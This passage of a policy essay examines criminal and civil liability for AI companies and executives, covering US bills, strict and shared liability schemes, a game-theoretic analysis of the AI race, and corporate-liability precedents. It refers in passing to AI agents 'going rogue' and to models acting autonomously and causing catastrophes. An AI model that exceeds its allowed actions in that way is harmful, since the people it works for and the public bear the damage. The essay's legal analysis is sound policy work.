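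Under *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, people could face up to 20 years in prison and companies a "corporate death penalty," according to Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill. The bill could punish an executive before any AI system had hurt anyone. Its weakness is that it defines superintelligence to include systems that match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and a prosecutor might argue that some current models already do. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill.

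Any of these bills that Congress does not pass by the beginning of January will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Trump opposes new rules, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. If everyone voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan laws but calls their scope and timing uncertain. One sign of Republican support is that the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved Senator Hawley's GUARD Act in April, according to his office. The act would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots encourage children to harm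 themselves.

### Making the company pay

Other proposals focus on companies. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would apply product liability to AI, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, Wu reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

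Darryl Slabe, who led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences as a policy adviser in Australia, proposes a new crime in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026). Prosecutors would have to prove that a company's AI system caused serious harm, but not what the system intended or which employee was at fault. To avoid conviction, the company would then have to prove that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe borrows this structure from a 2023 British law on failing to prevent fraud.

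The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, proposes a model bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill would make frontier developers pay for catastrophes their models cause, however careful they were. It defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A company could not defend itself by saying that its model had acted autonomously.

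Strict liability makes a company liable for harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Courts already apply it to dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. Under this rule, courts don't have to decide what counts as reasonable care in an industry with few settled standards, and companies have a reason to take precautions that no court would have thought to require. Slabe supports strict liability for some civil and regulatory cases but not for serious crimes, because he thinks convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express.

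The institute's bill is aimed at companies, but it might reach a chief executive more easily than the Hawley–Murphy bill would. It defines a developer to include any person who controls such a company "through day-to-day managerial authority" over the development, training, evaluation or release of models. Passive investors and directors without that authority are exempt. On a plain reading, a chief executive who approves each release could owe damages personally without having done anything wrong, though the wording may be meant mainly for parent companies.

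Even strict liability can't make a company pay money it does not have. Ben Gil Friedman, then a law student, addressed this problem in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025). He cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, far more than any AI company could pay. A company has no financial reason to worry about damages beyond the amount that would bankrupt it. Under Friedman's plan, the other frontier companies would have to cover the shortfall. If a catastrophe cost $900 billion and the company responsible could pay only $300 billion, its three equally risky rivals would each owe $200 billion.

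Companies that could be billed for a rival's damage would have good reason to watch one another. Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices, require audits and share tools for controlling AI. A company might take more risks if its rivals were going to share the cost, so he suggests making rivals pay only after the company responsible has run out of money. Each rival's share would depend on its riskiness, which he would estimate from figures such as computing power and revenue. The formula would need audit results as well, because those figures measure a company's size better than its care, and a large company that tested its models scrupulously would still owe a lot.

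Under the Price-Anderson Act, all nuclear reactor operators in the United States must contribute if damage from an accident exceeds the responsible operator's insurance. Keith's *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* (2026) reports that experts on a Washington panel discussed the act as a model for AI.

Friedman's plan also requires rivals to cooperate, and he would exempt their safety agreements from competition law if necessary. Hawley told a Senate hearing that he opposed any such exemption and said "no to them colluding any further", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Both men want companies to pay for the harm they do, but Hawley's position would make it harder for companies to work together to prevent that harm.

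### What a penalty does to the race

In the prisoner's dilemma between two companies, each gets 3 points if both are careful and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 1. Racing therefore gains a company 1 point whatever its rival does. Suppose a law imposes an expected penalty of 1.5 points for racing. If its rival is careful, a company then gets 3 by being careful and 2.5 by racing. If its rival races, it gets 1 by being careful and 0.5 by racing. Being careful is better in both cases, as it would be with any expected penalty above 1 point, so both companies are careful and get 3 points each without having to trust each other.

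If the law applies only to company A, A will be careful and B will go on racing. A then gets 1 and B gets 4, which leaves A worse off than if both had raced, and the public still faces the risk from B. A penalty aimed only at Altman would therefore prove leaders right when they say they would lose too much by holding back alone.

Most penalties are also uncertain. If a company that races has only a 5 per cent chance of having to pay, a penalty of *P* costs it 0.05*P* on average. That exceeds 1 only if *P* is above 20, five times the most a company can get in this game. If inspectors raised the chance to 25 per cent, any penalty above 4 would be enough. Better detection can substitute for harsher punishment, which is a reason to combine liability with outside evaluators and compulsory incident reports.

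In an assurance game, a smaller penalty also helps. When racing alone is worth only 2.5, a company will choose care only if it thinks its rival is more than two thirds likely to be careful. An expected penalty of 0.5 on racing lowers that threshold to one third, because 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) is greater than 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) − 0.5 whenever *p*, the probability that the rival is careful, is above one third.

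Personal penalties have an advantage over company fines when a leader gains more from racing than his company does. If money and status make racing alone worth 4 to him but only 2.5 to the company, a fine that shareholders pay may hardly change his choice. A fine he pays himself reduces his gain directly, and prison can deter even someone too rich to worry about fines.

Making executives at every AI company personally liable is a systemic measure because it changes every leader's incentives to race. Anyone who replaced Altman or Amodei would face the same penalty, so people who blame competition for AI risk can support such a law without blaming either man. Those who do blame Altman also have good reason to want the law to cover his rivals.

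### Bankruptcy, foreign rivals and harm beyond punishment

Executives often don't pay civil judgments themselves, though they would have to serve any prison sentence. Companies commonly promise to cover their officers' legal costs and buy insurance for them, so shareholders may end up paying for a judgment against a chief executive. The Future of Life Institute's bill stops developers from passing their liability to customers, but it does not stop a company from paying on behalf of a chief executive who also counts as a developer.

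A foreign company that the law does not reach is in the same position as company B. According to MeriTalk, most Republicans have emphasised the need to compete with China. The institute's bill would cover any model that people can use from within the state, so it would apply on paper to a Chinese company with American customers, but it would have little effect on a Chinese laboratory with no customers or assets in the United States. This objection is serious if the race is a prisoner's dilemma and less so if Chinese leaders would also be better off avoiding a race, but American legislators can't be sure that they would be.

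It is also hard to prove what an executive knew. Speakers on the panel Keith covered warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent had broken the law. If prosecutors have to prove knowledge, the division of work inside a large company will protect many of its leaders, but without that requirement prosecutors may convict someone who behaved reasonably.

Some harms are too large for any court to punish adequately. Nobody could prosecute anyone after human extinction, and no prison sentence is proportionate to a million deaths. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that safety regulation has an advantage over liability when the harm may exceed what the responsible party can pay, or when that party may escape a lawsuit.

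As a partial remedy, the law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested awarding extra damages in smaller cases to reflect the larger disaster that a developer risked. Suppose an incident did $10 million of damage but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion. The expected loss from the larger disaster was $1 billion, and a court could charge the company for that amount even though the disaster never happened. This would make near misses expensive, but the court would have to estimate a probability on which experts disagree widely. A rule that punished dangerous testing, as drunk-driving laws punish dangerous driving, would avoid that calculation.

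### How similar laws have worked

American courts can already convict an executive without proof that he knew about an offence. In the early 1970s, inspectors found rodents in warehouses belonging to Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees, and told its president, John Park. Park's staff assured him that the Baltimore manager was dealing with the problem there, but a later inspection found that rodents remained. A jury convicted Park, and the judge fined him $250. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in United States v. Park (1975) because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had not done so. Slabe explains that an officer could still escape conviction by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

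Tsetis's company sold supplements, which come under the same food and drug law, so this is probably the kind of liability that kept him awake at night. Prosecutors rarely use the doctrine, and the penalties are usually modest. Jack DeCoster and his son Peter each received three months in jail after their company's eggs caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010. In 2007 three executives of Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty over the misleading marketing of its painkiller OxyContin and agreed to pay $34.5 million. Punishing them did not reform the company, which pleaded guilty to further federal crimes in 2020.

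The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their companies' accounts, and wilfully certifying a false report can bring up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors soon charged Richard Scrushy, who headed HealthSouth, a health-care company that had exaggerated its profits by billions of dollars. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, but a jury acquitted Scrushy in 2005. Criminal cases over false certifications have been rare.

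Regulators have also used a part of the act that lets them recover bonuses after a company misstates its accounts. In 2011 Maynard Jenkins, the former head of the car-parts chain CSK Auto, agreed to return $2.8 million, although the SEC had not accused him of taking part in the fraud. This is strict liability for an individual, but it only took back money he had received based on false figures.

Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in 2008 that after Sarbanes-Oxley, companies manipulated their accounting estimates less but more often changed real business decisions, such as how much to spend on research, to meet profit targets. The act also changed auditing, so the improvement in accounting may have had little to do with executives having to sign the accounts. An AI executive who had to certify some tests might likewise shift the risk to work that the certificate did not cover.

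Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, comes closest to solving the problem of many hands. Each bank must tell regulators which senior manager is responsible for each part of its business. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager responsible for that area, but only if they prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament had decided that managers should have to prove they had taken such steps, but it repealed that requirement in May 2016, two months after the regime began. A separate criminal offence carries up to seven years in prison for reckless decisions that cause a bank to fail, but nobody is known to have been tried for it.

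Fines have also been few. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over a botched computer migration that locked many customers out of their accounts. TSB itself had paid £48.65 million.

Abarca's case illustrates the scapegoating objection, that a company or regulator under pressure to punish someone will choose a convenient person below the top. Regulators found that he had not done enough to check whether TSB's main supplier was ready, but they fined no other TSB executive over the migration. He could have deserved his penalty and still been a scapegoat if others deserved one too.

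The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, evaluated the regime in 2020, and about 95 per cent of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. Firms have a reason to tell their regulator this, and nobody has shown that the regime made banks fail less often. Still, a similar map of responsibilities at OpenAI would have settled in advance who could stop the hacking tests and made it much easier to find out why nobody did.

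### What the companies have asked for

In spring 2026 OpenAI supported Illinois SB 3444, a bill that would have protected frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer that had published reports on safety and transparency would have been liable only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, not through ordinary carelessness. The Future of Life Institute would make companies liable for disasters above much the same thresholds.

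OpenAI said it wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules. A company might also reasonably fear that one lawsuit would destroy it, but insurance or a shared fund could address that fear without leaving victims to bear the loss. Anthropic opposed SB 3444, and Amodei's later proposals would keep companies liable for carelessness.

Anthropic has also lobbied for a federal bill of its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Outside evaluators would test frontier models, and only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to block a model that risked causing $1 billion in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people. The bill has the advantage of binding Anthropic's rivals as well as Anthropic, but these thresholds would let through models that could do a great deal of harm on a smaller scale.

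Developers can also use contracts to shift responsibility. Dickinson Wright says that one of the biggest providers of AI agents now tells business customers that they are "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause makes customers bear losses from faults in the model's training, which they could not have prevented.

Companies and their leaders have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state laws on AI, raised about $125 million in 2025 for the 2026 campaigns. Its largest donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million with his wife. One of the committee's first targets was Alex Bores, the author of New York's RAISE Act. Meta set aside tens of millions of dollars for state races. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group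 that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

This spending makes it harder for leaders to claim that they are trapped in the race. A leader caught in a prisoner's dilemma should welcome a penalty that applies to every company, because it would raise his own company's payoff from 2 to 3. If he spends millions to defeat such a law, he may expect to win the race, or he may care more about his own gains than about the danger. Either way, he is helping to preserve the competitive pressure he uses as an excuse, much as Citigroup did.

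The donations do not prove this about every donor. Brockman gave as an individual, not for OpenAI, and Leading the Future says it wants one national framework in place of many state laws. A leader can also have good reasons to oppose a particular bill, for example because it is vague or does not account for foreign rivals. That leader would be more convincing if he proposed amendments that fixed those faults but kept his own company liable.
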